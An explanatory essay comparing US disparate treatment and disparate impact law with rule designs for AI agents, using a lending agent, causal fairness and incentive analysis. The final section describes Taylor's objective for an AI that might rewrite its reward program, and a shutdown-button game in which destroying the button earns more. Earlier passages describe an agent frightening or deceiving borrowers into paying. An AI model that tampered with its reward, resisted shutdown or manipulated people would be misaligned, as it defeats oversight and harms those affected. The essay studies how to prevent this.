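# Disparate treatment and disparate impact as models for rules on how AI agents decide

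## The two doctrines and the channels an AI agent uses

Discrimination law in the United States has two doctrines, one restricting the reasons for a decision and the other its outcomes. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, such as race, sex or age, that a statute forbids as a basis for the decision. Disparate impact means disproportionate harm to a protected group from a neutral rule, one that mentions no protected trait and may have no bad motive behind it. Such a rule is unlawful unless whoever uses it can justify it. Both doctrines took shape in employment cases under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on discrimination at work, and Congress and the courts have since extended them unevenly to housing and credit.

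People who build or regulate AI agents, which pursue goals by taking actions rather than only answering questions, face a roughly similar choice. They can write rules about the agent's reasons and methods, such as a ban on considering a certain fact or on using a certain kind of pressure to get a result. Or they can write rules about outcomes, such as a limit on some harm or on the gap between two groups, with exceptions for good justifications. Whether the law's sixty years of experience with both kinds of rule can help them choose is an open question. The answer depends on details that a one-line definition leaves out, especially who has to prove what and which justifications count.

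### Disparate treatment

Title VII makes it unlawful to refuse to hire a person, to fire them or otherwise to disadvantage them at work "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". Most of the argument is about the words "because of". The Supreme Court's fullest recent account of them is in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which held that an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender discriminates because of sex. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, used a but-for test, under which a factor is a cause if changing it alone would change the outcome. He imagined two employees, a man and a woman, who are both attracted to men and are otherwise alike in every respect that matters to the employer. If the employer fires the man for this attraction and keeps the woman, the man's sex is a but-for cause of his firing.

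The but-for test is broad. Most events have several but-for causes (a car crash can happen both because one driver ran a red light and because the other failed to signal), so an employer cannot escape liability by pointing to another factor that also contributed. The employer's name for its reason and the absence of ill will are also irrelevant. In 1991 Congress made Title VII violations even easier to prove by requiring a worker to show only that the trait was "a motivating factor". An employer that proves it would have made the same decision without considering the trait avoids damages but is still found to have violated the law. Some other statutes, including the one on age discrimination at work, still require but-for causation.

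An accurate generalisation does not excuse disparate treatment either. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power used to deduct larger pension contributions from women's pay than from men's because women, on average, live longer and so draw their pensions for longer. The generalisation was true, but the Supreme Court struck the scheme down in *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978) because Title VII protects individuals, and many individual women die younger than the average man. This may be the most instructive of these cases for machine prediction, since a learning system would use a trait for its predictive value.

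Employers seldom announce a forbidden reason, so courts needed a way to infer one. *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973) gave them a procedure. Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist in St. Louis, lost his job at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas in a layoff. He protested against the company's hiring practices, at one point joining a group who stalled their cars on the roads to the plant. When the company later advertised for mechanics he applied, and the company turned him down, citing the protest. The Court set out how such a case should run:

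1. The worker makes a first showing: he belongs to a protected group, he applied with the right qualifications, the employer rejected him, and the employer then went on looking for people with qualifications like his.
2. The employer must offer a legitimate, non-discriminatory reason. It has to produce some evidence for the reason, but it does not have to persuade the court that this was the real one.
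3. The worker must then show that the reason is a pretext, a cover for discrimination.

The worker bears the burden of persuasion throughout. The Court suggested that the worker could show pretext with evidence that the company had kept or rehired white workers who did something about as serious as blocking the roads. This comparison applies the but-for test with a real second person in place of the imagined one. It is a weak version of the test because two real employees always differ in more than race. Under later cases, a jury that disbelieves the employer's explanation may infer discrimination but does not have to.

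The procedure has many critics. *The erosion of McDonnell Douglas*, a briefing for employers by the law firm Constangy, Brooks, Smith & Prophete, describes it as the primary method for judging claims that rest on circumstantial evidence. The briefing also reports Justice Clarence Thomas's complaint that the procedure has no basis in the text of Title VII and may distort rulings at summary judgment, the stage at which a judge decides whether a case needs a trial. The Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian public-interest law firm, objects mainly to the last step. It argues that because employers can always offer some reason, employees must prove pretext, which is a heavier burden than the statute imposes. The firm took this argument to the Supreme Court on behalf of Julio Licinio, a former medical school dean. The Court denied his petition on 12 January 2026 without asking the other side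 for a response, according to Nelson Mullins' *The U.S. Supreme Court Rejects the Opportunity to Overturn McDonnell Douglas*.

Two more petitions reached the justices that autumn, one from William Shelton, who is suing a housing authority in Ohio, and one from Emily Laughlin, who is suing Miami-Dade County. Law360's *Justices Get Chance To Tackle Growing Criticism Of Bias Test* previewed both, and the U.S. Supreme Court's docket in *Emily Laughlin, Petitioner v. Miami-Dade County, Florida* (2026) lists hers for the private conference of 28 September. Neither document gives the result, because both predate the conference. Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit* reports that in October the Court refused another petition to revisit the procedure, from a Black career counselor whom a government contractor had fired. The justices usually hold such a case when they have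 just agreed to decide the same question in another one, so the October refusal suggests, but does not prove, that they also declined to hear Shelton's and Laughlin's cases. For now, trial courts still use the *McDonnell Douglas* procedure.

### Disparate impact

The second doctrine, disparate impact, arose from employment rules at Duke Power's Dan River power station in North Carolina. Until 1965 the company employed Black workers there only in the Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other operating department. Since 1955 it had required a high-school diploma of recruits to every department except Labor. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it began requiring those recruits to pass two commercial aptitude tests as well, the Wonderlic and the Bennett. Workers already in the Labor Department could transfer out with a diploma or, from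 that September, by passing both tests.

Neither requirement mentioned race. But in the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, against 12 percent of Black men. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, had found in another case that a set of tests including these two passed 58 percent of white candidates and 6 percent of Black ones. White employees without diplomas who had joined before the diploma rule were doing their jobs well and winning promotions. So the requirements kept out Black workers at a far higher rate than white ones, and no one had shown that they selected better workers.

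In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) the Supreme Court held unanimously that the company's job requirements violated Title VII. The lower courts had found no discriminatory purpose behind the requirements. Chief Justice Warren Burger did not disturb that finding, and he noted that the company helped to pay for its workers' schooling. The requirements were still unlawful because he read the statute to also cover practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". An employer could keep such a practice only if it was genuinely related to job performance. Burger added that Title VII did not require employers to prefer a less qualified candidate because of a minority background, and that it allowed tests that measured the person for the job.

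For twenty years disparate impact rested on case law. In 1989 the Court weakened the doctrine in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* by requiring the employer only to produce some evidence of a justification, which the worker then had to disprove. Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII and put the burden of proving the justification back on the employer. A claim now has up to three steps.

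The worker starts by identifying a particular employment practice and proving that it causes a disparity. A complaint that the workforce as a whole looks unbalanced will not do. There is an exception for decision processes whose elements nobody can separate for analysis, and a court may treat such a process as a single practice. The drafters were thinking of human personnel decisions, but a score that a neural network computes from several hundred inputs seems to fit the wording well. (That is an inference from the text of the Act, which predates such systems.)

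The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The Act does not define this phrase, and courts have disagreed about how much it demands. But the Act does place the burden of persuasion on the employer. In this respect the employer is much worse off than under *McDonnell Douglas*, where it only has to state a reason to shift the burden back to the worker.

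If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a different practice that serves the same purpose with less disparity. *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977) illustrates the idea. Alabama required its prison guards to be at least five feet two inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds, which would have excluded about 41 percent of American women and less than 1 percent of men. The state argued that guards had to be strong. The Court replied that if strength was required, the state could test applicants for it.

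How large must a disparity be? In 1978 the federal enforcement agencies adopted a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule: a selection rate for one group below four fifths of the rate for the most successful group generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose a lender receives 200 applications from each of two groups and approves 100 from the first and 60 from the second. The approval rates are 0.5 and 0.3, and the ratio is

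0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6,

which is well short of 0.8. To reach the line the lender would have had to approve 80 applicants from the second group, twenty more than it did. For comparison, the diploma rates in *Griggs* give a ratio of about 0.35 and the test results about 0.10.

The agencies that wrote the rule knew it was crude. With 20 applicants in each group, and approvals of 10 and 6, the ratio is again 0.6, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance because it is about 1.3 standard errors, compared with about 4 in the larger example. The agencies' guidelines therefore allow for small samples, and courts often ask for a test of statistical significance as well. The ratio also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. A lender that approves 95 percent of one group and 80 percent of another passes with a ratio of 0.84, although it refuses the second group four times as often.

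The law professor Gail Heriot argues in *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal* (2020) that it is hard to name a job qualification in actual use that has no disparate impact on any racial, ethnic, religious or other protected group. With enough groups to compare, she is unlikely to be far wrong. If she is right, the first step of a claim filters out few practices. A numerical threshold helps by excluding small gaps, but which practices survive then depends mainly on business necessity, a term Congress left undefined.

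### Which excuses count

A strong business reason helps a defendant against a claim of disparate impact, but the 1991 Act bars business necessity as a defence to intentional discrimination, which is disparate treatment. For example, a shop that refuses to employ Black sales staff because its customers would buy less from them could not defend the refusal by proving that it would lose sales.

Title VII's ban on reasons has one exception, the bona fide occupational qualification. An employer may select by religion, sex or national origin where the trait is reasonably necessary to the normal operation of that particular business. The exception never covers race or colour, and courts read it narrowly for the other traits. In *Dothard*, the Court struck down the height and weight rule but let Alabama reserve for men the guard posts in direct contact with inmates of its male maximum-security prisons,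 because of the exceptional violence there. The battery maker Johnson Controls barred women who could bear children from jobs that exposed them to lead. In 1991 the Court held that a wish to protect unborn children did not make an explicit sex rule neutral, and that the exception did not apply because fertile women made batteries as well as anyone.

Title VII also allows compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination, but limits disparate-impact claimants to remedies such as back pay and an order to change the practice.

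The ban on reasons is narrow and nearly absolute, while the limit on outcomes is broad and negotiable. A rule-writer who copies this structure and puts some behaviour of an agent under the ban is deciding that no benefit, however large, will count in its favour. If the behaviour falls under the limit instead, people can argue about its benefits in every case.

In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a disproportionate racial impact does not by itself make an official act unconstitutional. Unsuccessful Black applicants to the District of Columbia police force had challenged a test of verbal skill that Black candidates failed about four times as often as white ones. The Court required challengers to prove a discriminatory purpose; impact is evidence of purpose but seldom enough alone. Justice Byron White gave the practical reason that a contrary rule would cast doubt on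 many tax, welfare and licensing laws that burden poorer people more, and therefore Black Americans more than white ones. Liability for impact alone thus exists only where a statute creates it. Congress can repeal such a statute, and an agency can stop bringing disparate impact cases, as the Federal Trade Commission has done according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

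*Davis* was about impact without proof of purpose, and the Supreme Court has now agreed to hear a case about the reverse. Balingit (2026) reports in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* that parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, say the school district designed a race-neutral admissions policy for four selective middle schools to admit more Black and Latino pupils and fewer Asian American ones. Under the current version, pupils qualify for a lottery through their standardised test scores, and those from more affluent schools, where Asian American pupils are concentrated, need higher scores. The lower courts dismissed the suit because Asian American pupils still made up a larger share of those admitted than of those who applied. The parents' lawyers argue that this comparison is not enough.

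The justices will decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove that a neutral policy intentionally discriminates against it. If not, a policy adopted for a discriminatory reason could be unlawful even where the group as a whole comes out ahead. That would separate the two doctrines more clearly than the cases do now. The ruling could also affect how disparate impact works in employment, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

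### A lending agent and its causal diagram

To see how the two doctrines might apply to AI agents, suppose a bank runs one that does two jobs. It scores loan applicants and approves those above a cut-off. It then sends the borrowers reminders, offers of new terms and letters about missed payments. The bank trains the agent to maximise the amount borrowers repay.

Title VII covers employment, not lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids creditors to discriminate against applicants by race, sex, age and some other traits, and the Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers home loans. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015 but has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows them. The example borrows only the form of the rules from Title VII, where it is clearest.

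A causal diagram is a drawing with a name for each quantity and an arrow from one to another wherever changing the first would change the second. If the drawing also marks which quantities the agent decides and which it tries to maximise, it is a causal influence diagram. For the scoring job, arrows run from income and repayment history to the score, from the score to the loan decision, and from the decision to the money repaid. The application has no box for race. But race has affected where people live in American cities, through generations of segregation, and the agent has learned to take account of the postcode. So there is also this path:

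race → postcode → score → loan decision → money repaid

The diagram for the letters starts with what the agent writes. A letter changes what the borrower believes (for example, that a payment fell due on Friday), and the belief leads to a payment. A letter can also frighten the borrower into paying. And it may keep the borrower awake for a night, which has no effect on the payment, so the diagram has an arrow leading to the lost sleep but none from there towards the payment.

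A channel is any route by which a fact reaches the agent's decision or the agent's action reaches its goal. Which facts the agent may respond to is a separate question from which means it may use to reach its goal.

To start with the way in, suppose the cut-off is 640. An applicant's income and history earn her 660 points, but the agent deducts 40 for her postcode and refuses her at 620. If only her race were different, the agent would still have refused her, because it never receives that information and her score stays at 620. If her address also changed, as it might have if she had been of another race, the agent might have approved her. The but-for test involves changing one thing, but by itself it does not specify which other things should change as a result.

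*Bostock* contains a version of the same dispute. Gorsuch switched the employee's sex and held the attraction to men constant. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that this biases the comparison, because the man and the woman in the example then also differ in sexual orientation, which was what the employer cared about. The two justices disagreed about what to hold fixed. A causal diagram at least makes that choice visible by showing which arrows may carry the change.

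Under existing law, the treatment of the postcode depends on how it came to be in the score. If the bank included it because it tracks race, that is disparate treatment, even though race appears nowhere in the file. A postcode included because it predicts default is a neutral practice, and whether it is unlawful under disparate impact depends on the size of the disparity, business necessity and the alternatives. Neither description quite fits the example, because nobody at the bank chose the postcode. The agent found in training that using it brought in more money, so it is far from obvious which doctrine should apply.

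Both doctrines govern who gets a job or a loan. They don't cover the channels through which an agent acts on people, such as how a lender gets a borrower to pay. Still, the two forms of rule carry over. "Do not obtain payment through fear or false beliefs" rules out certain channels however much money they would bring in, just as disparate treatment law rules out race as a reason. Under "Keep the distress among borrowers below a certain level unless there is a good justification", the agent is free to choose its methods and is judged by the result, as under disparate impact. No court has drawn this parallel, and it applies only to the form of the rules, because a frightened borrower need not belong to any protected group.

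Consumer law offers some evidence that rules of the first form can work on this side too. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act of 1977 forbids professional debt collectors to harass people or make false statements, such as threatening arrest over an ordinary unpaid debt. A collector cannot defend such a threat by arguing that it worked or that the business could not survive without such threats. The statute does not limit how worried borrowers may become, and it could hardly do so, since even a truthful letter about a missed payment will worry many of them.

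That last point requires distinguishing a means from a side effect, which is a change that the agent causes but does not use to reach its goal. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that the effect does not occur and see whether the plan still works. A letter that threatens arrest is unlikely to bring in any money if it does not frighten the borrower. An honest reminder still tells the borrower that the payment is due, even if the borrower loses no sleep over it. A ban on acting through fear would therefore prohibit the threat but allow the reminder, even if the reminder caused more misery in total. Whether that is a merit or a defect of the ban depends a good deal on how much total misery there is.

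### Legal concepts as a blueprint

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys a field called legal alignment, which studies how to design AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. The paper divides the field into three pathways. First, a system might comply with the content of the law, as when a coding agent respects copyright while building a website. Second, it might use methods of legal interpretation to work out what an ambiguous instruction such as "respect privacy" requires. Third, its designers might use legal concepts and institutions as a structural blueprint for problems of trust, reliability and cooperation, including problems that no statute addresses.

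The comparison between the two doctrines and the two kinds of rule for agents belongs to the blueprint pathway because it borrows the law's structure, as when a rule about fear takes the form of disparate treatment. The bank's duty to obey the credit statutes concerns the law's content instead. Kolt and colleagues take their examples of structural borrowing from other areas of law: agency law, which defines how far an agent's authority extends and when the agent should ask its principal for instructions; the fiduciary duty of loyalty; and shareholders' rights to information and control. Their worked case is an AI assistant that handles a user's financial transactions, stays within a defined scope, avoids conflicts of interest and asks when it is unsure.

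The general proposal for legal alignment does not discuss disparate treatment or disparate impact. It mentions discrimination law only in passing, for instance as one of the bodies of law that a medical classifier should comply with, and it lists discriminatory decisions among the unlawful acts that legal alignment could help to prevent. A related essay, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), instead compares AI models to judges, who must extend rules and precedents to cases that nobody foresaw. The lending agent is in the position of the employer or lender whose decisions the judge reviews. The general proposal therefore gives some justification for trying discrimination law as a blueprint, but no evidence that it is a good one.

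Kolt and colleagues also point out that many areas of law use concepts made for human beings, such as intent and *mens rea* (the guilty mind that most crimes require), which do not apply straightforwardly to AI systems. This is a serious difficulty for the constitutional rule in *Washington v. Davis*, because a challenger has to prove a purpose. The but-for test is less affected, because an auditor can change one fact in an application, run the lending agent again and compare the two decisions without first settling whether the agent intends anything. Pretext is harder to apply to an AI agent, because calling a stated reason a pretext means claiming that some other reason was the real one.

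## The case for forbidding reasons: what an agent may not respond to

A simple rule on reasons would forbid the lending agent to let an applicant's race affect whether she gets a loan. The best argument for such a rule probably comes from *Manhart*. The Los Angeles pension scheme relied on an assumption that was true of women as a group but false of many individual women, and the ban on using sex protected all of them. Rules on outcomes usually compare group averages, so an applicant whom the bank refuses because of her race may have no complaint under such a rule if the bank approves enough other people of her race.

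A ban on reasons can also apply before anyone is harmed, because an engineer can already examine whether an agent responds to race, or would gain by doing so. A gap in approval rates shows up only after many decisions, and the four-fifths ratio is close to meaningless for the first few dozen.

Whoever writes the ban also doesn't have to rank outcomes. Business necessity is no defence to disparate treatment, so a court never has to decide how much extra profit would make up for one refusal on grounds of race. This may matter more for AI agents than for employers, since a system trained to maximise something will tend to exploit any mistake in how the rule-writer weighs one outcome against another.

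All three arguments assume we know what it means for race to "affect" a decision. This was unclear in the lending example, because race reached the score only through the postcode. Research on causal fairness, which uses causal diagrams to study discrimination, offers several precise definitions that lead to quite different bans.

### Direct and indirect effects

Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, represent the two legal doctrines as paths through a causal diagram. Their standard diagram contains the protected trait, the outcome, mediators that the trait may have influenced (such as education), and confounders that are associated with the trait but not caused by it (such as age). A direct effect runs straight from the trait to the outcome, while an indirect effect runs through a mediator. The remaining association, which comes from the confounders, is called a spurious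 effect.

The direct effect of a trait on a loan approval is

P(approval if the trait changes but the mediators stay as they were) − P(approval if nothing changes).

For the indirect effect, the mediators change as they would if the trait had changed, while the decision-maker goes on seeing the old trait.

Their main illustration is an invented model, loosely based on a dispute about admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In the model, the admission rate is 14 percentage points higher for men than for women. Suppose that 70 percent of men and 50 percent of women apply to science departments, which admit 80 percent of their applicants, and that everyone else applies to arts and humanities departments, which admit 10 percent. The admission rates are then

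men: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59

women: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45.

No department treats the sexes differently, so the whole gap is indirect. But a university that ignored the choice of department and favored men, admitting 24 percent of them and 10 percent of women, would have the same gap, and all of it would be direct. A court that saw only the overall admission rates for men and women could not tell the two universities apart.

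In Plečko and Bareinboim's translation, disparate treatment is the direct effect. Disparate impact covers the indirect and spurious effects, except those that run through variables on a list called the business necessity set. An analyst first tests whether the direct effect is zero, with no exemptions. She then tests the other effects only for variables not on the list. She clears the first university if choice of department is on the list, and reports evidence of disparate impact if it isn't. She cannot determine from the admissions data which variables belong on the list.

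The procedure gives less certain results on real data than in the example. Plečko and Bareinboim apply it to 2018 census data on US government employees, among whom men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. They estimate a direct effect of $9,980 and an indirect effect of $5,126 through family status, education and work. The first figure calls for caution because the direct effect is whatever the recorded mediators don't explain. If men and women differ in some way that affects pay but is missing from the data, the procedure counts the effect of that difference as disparate treatment.

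*Decomposing Discrimination* (2026), a study of mortgage refusals in the United States, quantifies this kind of doubt. An unrecorded factor linked to both race and refusal by a risk ratio of 1.68 would be enough to cancel its estimate of the direct effect. Credit scores, which the public mortgage records omit, are an obvious candidate.

Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, represent business necessity as a string of zeros and ones, with one digit for each path from the trait to the prediction. A zero means that the path must carry no influence. All zeros gives statistical parity, under which the score is unrelated to race, and all ones gives predictive parity, under which people with the same score repay at the same rate whatever their race. A score can satisfy both only if race is unrelated to repayment, but a designer can choose a point between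 them by setting the digit for each path.

A path whose digit is one may influence the prediction only as much as it influences the real outcome. If income is a permitted path, the lending agent's score may reflect racial differences in income only as far as they affect repayment. *Decomposing Discrimination* notes that business necessity does not excuse disparate treatment under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which implies that the digit for the direct path is always zero.

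### Response incentives

These methods measure discrimination in decisions already made. To apply a ban in advance, a designer needs to know which facts a system will learn to use. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, approach this by asking what the best possible agent would do. They start with a causal influence diagram like the one for the lending agent. A policy is the agent's rule for turning its observations into a decision, and an optimal policy gets the highest expected score on the agent's objective.

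Write ε for all the background chance in a particular case, meaning everything that the diagram leaves out. D(ε) is the decision that the agent takes in that case, and Dₓ(ε) is the decision it would take if someone set the variable X to the value x and let the consequences run through the diagram. A policy responds to X if, for at least one x and one ε,

Dₓ(ε) ≠ D(ε).

X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to X. If even one optimal policy ignores X, there is no response incentive.

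This definition is close to the but-for test in *Bostock*, but it also specifies what to hold fixed when X changes, which Justices Gorsuch and Alito disagreed about. Here, everything that X affects changes with it.

Often a designer can find out whether a response incentive is possible without knowing any of the numbers. The test has two steps:

1. Go through the facts that the agent observes and delete the arrow into the decision from each one that carries no useful information. A fact carries none if, once the decision and the other observed facts are known, it is independent of the part of the objective that the decision can influence.
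2. In the diagram that remains, look for a directed path, one that follows the arrows forwards, from X to the decision.

According to Theorem 12 of the paper, the diagram admits a response incentive on X if and only if there is such a path. "Admits" means that some set of numbers consistent with the diagram would produce the incentive, so a path shows only that the incentive is possible. The absence of a path rules it out, because every problem of this kind has an optimal policy that uses only the useful observations, and without a path X cannot affect them. For the other direction, Everitt and colleagues construct a guessing game on any diagram that has a path. The agent must match a hidden coin toss and needs one observation as a clue, but a change to X destroys the clue. Any policy that plays this game well has to respond to X.

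Their worked example is a university that predicts applicants' grades in order to decide whom to admit. The predictor sees each applicant's gender and high school. In this imaginary population, race affects which school people attend, the school affects how good their education is, and education determines the grade. Gender affects none of these. The paths from race are

race → high school → education → grade

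race → high school → predicted grade

and the predictor's objective is accuracy, which depends on the grade and the predicted grade.

High school helps predict grades, so the first step keeps its arrow into the prediction, and the second step finds a path from race through high school to the prediction. Gender does not help here, so the first step removes its arrow and leaves no path. The predictor may therefore have an incentive to respond to race, which is not one of its inputs, but it has none to respond to gender, which is an input.

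Suppose that half the applicants come from a school whose graduates average 75 at the university and half from one whose graduates average 65, and that the university trains the predictor to minimise squared error. The best predictions are then 75 for the first group and 65 for the second. If an applicant from the second school would have gone to the first had she been of another race, her prediction would have been 75 instead of 65. Adjusting for gender, by contrast, would only make the predictions worse.

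Everitt and colleagues suggest removing high school from the predictor's inputs. This cuts the only path from race to the prediction, so the response incentive disappears. With the numbers above, the predictor would predict 70 for everyone, and its average squared error would rise by 25.

Removing the high school from the predictor's inputs takes away its means of responding to race, but also makes another means useful for prediction. When the high school was an input, an applicant's race added no information about her grade. Without the high school, race becomes informative, and a predictor with access to it would use it. In practice, this can happen through an unexpected correlation between race and some other input.

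*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) discusses a test that would lead to different advice for the university. The test draws on an earlier argument that a classifier has no incentive for disparate treatment if inferring a trait would not improve its performance. Under the combined test, a system has an incentive to be unfair only if information about the trait would improve its performance and it also has a response incentive on the trait. The original predictor passes because information about race would not improve its performance, so the university could keep high school as an input. The disagreement is over whether race's influence through the high school should count as a response to race.

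### Counterfactual fairness

It does count under counterfactual fairness, a condition that Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A policy is counterfactually fair if, for every applicant with trait a and observed details pa, every other value a′ of the trait and every decision d,

Pr(Dₐ′ = d | pa, a) = Pr(D = d | pa, a).

In words, given everything known about the applicant, each decision would have been just as likely if her trait had been different. Her observed details may change along with the trait, as her high school did.

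Theorem 14 in *Agent Incentives* shows that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to a trait if and only if the trait has a response incentive. One direction is easy to prove. If some optimal policy never responds to the trait, changing the trait changes none of its decisions, so that policy is fair. The converse is harder because a policy can respond to a trait and still be counterfactually fair. For example, a lender might toss a coin for each applicant and approve women on heads and men on tails. Changing an applicant's sex would always reverse the decision, but every applicant has a 50 percent chance of approval.

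The theorem adds a distinction between unfairness that is possible and unfairness that training rewards. Kusner and colleagues had shown that a decision can be counterfactually unfair only if there is a directed path from the trait to the decision. The university's original design has such a path for both race and gender. By Theorem 14, the designers should worry more about race, because an accurate predictor must be unfair with respect to race if the incentive is present.

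However, the theorem is about optimal policies in a known diagram. A trained model may not be optimal, and the diagram may be wrong. A model can learn to depend on gender even if this doesn't improve its predictions beyond the training data, for instance because the men in a small training sample happened to have better grades. Even an optimal model might use gender to break a tie between two equally good predictions, since the lack of an incentive guarantees only that some optimal policy ignores gender. A poor model might also fail to use the high school.

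Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to know the causal relationships, and say that these often follow from how a designer has built the agent and its objective. That seems right for the arrow from high school to the prediction, but it helps much less with the arrow from race to high school, which is a claim about society that people may dispute. *Causal Humility* (2026) argues more generally that conclusions about causal fairness depend more heavily on a correct causal model than statistical measures do. The graphical test also cannot distinguish a tiny response incentive from a huge one.

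Within those limits, the analysis suits a ban that applies in advance. Carey and colleagues think the main virtue of the analysis is that people can use it to judge a whole training regime before anyone examines a particular model. A bank could use it to choose the inputs and the objective, then separately test the finished agent for dependences that the analysis did not predict.

### Three versions of the ban

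The bank could write its ban in three ways, each stricter than the last. The earlier applicant earns 660 points for her income and history but loses 40 for her postcode, which puts her below the cut-off of 640.

The mildest version of the rule withholds the applicant's race from the agent. The bank still refuses her a loan even though the lending agent already complies with this rule.

The next version removes the direct effect of race. Deleting the race box may not achieve this, even though a model can respond only to what it receives, because what counts as direct depends on which mediators are in the diagram. Suppose the agent also reads a letter from each applicant, and the diagram has no separate variable for names or dialect. Any influence of race through those clues then counts as a direct effect, and it remains after the box is deleted. This version doesn't help our applicant either,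 because her postcode is a mediator and its influence is indirect.

The strictest version removes every unjustified path. If nothing justifies using the postcode, the bank must restore the 40 points, and she gets the loan. If the bank can show that part of the deduction reflects, say, the flood risk to the house that secures the loan, it may keep that part.

Disparate treatment law most resembles the ban on direct effects. As Plečko and Bareinboim observe, courts compare the person with someone similarly situated outside the protected group, which amounts to changing the trait and holding the rest constant. The match is imperfect because a bank's motive for using postcodes matters in law, but two banks with different motives can have identical causal diagrams.

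Counterfactual fairness forbids more than this law because it counts every causal path from the trait to the decision. If Duke Power had proved that people with diplomas did the work better, Title VII would have let it keep the diploma rule, at least if no less discriminatory alternative was available. The rule would still have been counterfactually unfair, since race affected who finished high school. A counterfactually fair lender would likewise have to remove any effect of race from each applicant's income. Counterfactual fairness is also stricter than disparate impact, which has a necessity defence, although *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats it as a formal version of disparate impact.

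Carey and colleagues report the criticism that counterfactual fairness classes too many decisions as unfair for this reason. The usual fix is to exempt paths through a "resolving" variable, which legitimately explains the difference. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) gives an example from educational testing. A test question is fair if group membership affects how well someone answers it only through their ability in the subject, but unfair if group membership affects the answer directly.

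Counterfactual fairness also forbids less in one respect. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a company where women do their jobs better than men, by an amount worth one unit of salary, and where an executive's unconscious bias gives men one extra unit. The two effects cancel out, so any given woman would earn the same if she were a man. The pay scheme is therefore counterfactually fair, even though the executive underpays women for their work. To forbid this, a rule must apply to each causal path from sex to salary separately.

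A rule about unjustified paths does look at them one at a time, but someone has to decide which are justified. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes this as a decision for institutions, which is a concern if the bank is judging its own decisions. Title VII at least makes the employer prove necessity in court, whereas Plečko and Bareinboim's procedure takes the list of justified paths as an input. Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, argue that whether an effect is justified is an ethical question that data cannot answer. They also apply the justification to individual arrows in the causal diagram, which makes the problem harder. On their account, if discrimination kept people of one race out of certain neighbourhoods, a decision based on postcodes has an unfair result even when using postcodes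 is itself justified.

So the strictest version gives up one of the advantages of a ban on reasons. To decide whether using the postcode is justified, the bank or its regulator has to compare outcomes, weighing better predictions against the harm to people like our applicant.

Counterfactual fairness is also much harder to check than a direct effect. An auditor can test for a direct effect by rerunning the agent with only the race or the name changed, as often as she likes, which she could not do with a human official. To test for counterfactual fairness, she would also have to know where this particular applicant would have lived and what the applicant would have earned if she had been of another race (assuming that the question makes sense at all). Plečko and Bareinboim prove that where there are mediators, even someone with the complete causal diagram cannot in general work this out from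 records of past decisions. Average direct and indirect effects are easier to estimate from such records, given a correct diagram and no hidden common causes. A regulator could therefore hope to enforce a limit on the average influence of postcodes, but could seldom prove that this applicant was refused a loan because of her race.

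## The case for forbidding reasons: what an agent may not act through

The bans on postcodes and other traces of race restrict what information can influence the lending agent's decision. A ban can also restrict the means the agent uses, such as frightening borrowers into paying. Such a rule allows some part of the world to change but forbids the agent to use that change to achieve its goal.

If the bank instead deducted points for every frightened borrower, it would have to measure fear and decide how heavily to penalise it. A ban requires no such weighting, but it is hard to turn "do not use this" into something that a training process can maximise.

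### Ignoring one channel

Taylor (2016) wrote down an early version of such an objective in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* and credited the idea to Chris Olah. In Taylor's example, an AI system maximises a reward signal that a program computes, so it could raise its reward by rewriting the program. Taylor wanted the system to keep seeking reward but get no credit for changing the program.

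Call the action A, the thing to ignore B and the outcome C, and let U(C) be the value of the outcome. Taylor's device is to draw two actions separately. A determines B, and A′ determines everything else:

v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], where A ~ d, B ~ P(B | do(A)), A′ ~ d′ and C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B)).

Here d and d′ are probability distributions over actions, "~" means "drawn from", and "do" marks a variable that someone sets rather than observes. The agent compares options for d′ while d stays fixed, so none of its options can change B. Since d is meant to describe the agent's actual behavior, Taylor counts d as optimal only if no d′ scores higher against d than d itself does.

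Taylor tries this on a game with a shutdown button. Paperclips have value if the button stays up, and shutting down has value if it goes down.

| Action | Button ends up | Value if up | Value if down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | up | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | down | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips (a human then presses the button) | down | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | up | 9 | 0 |

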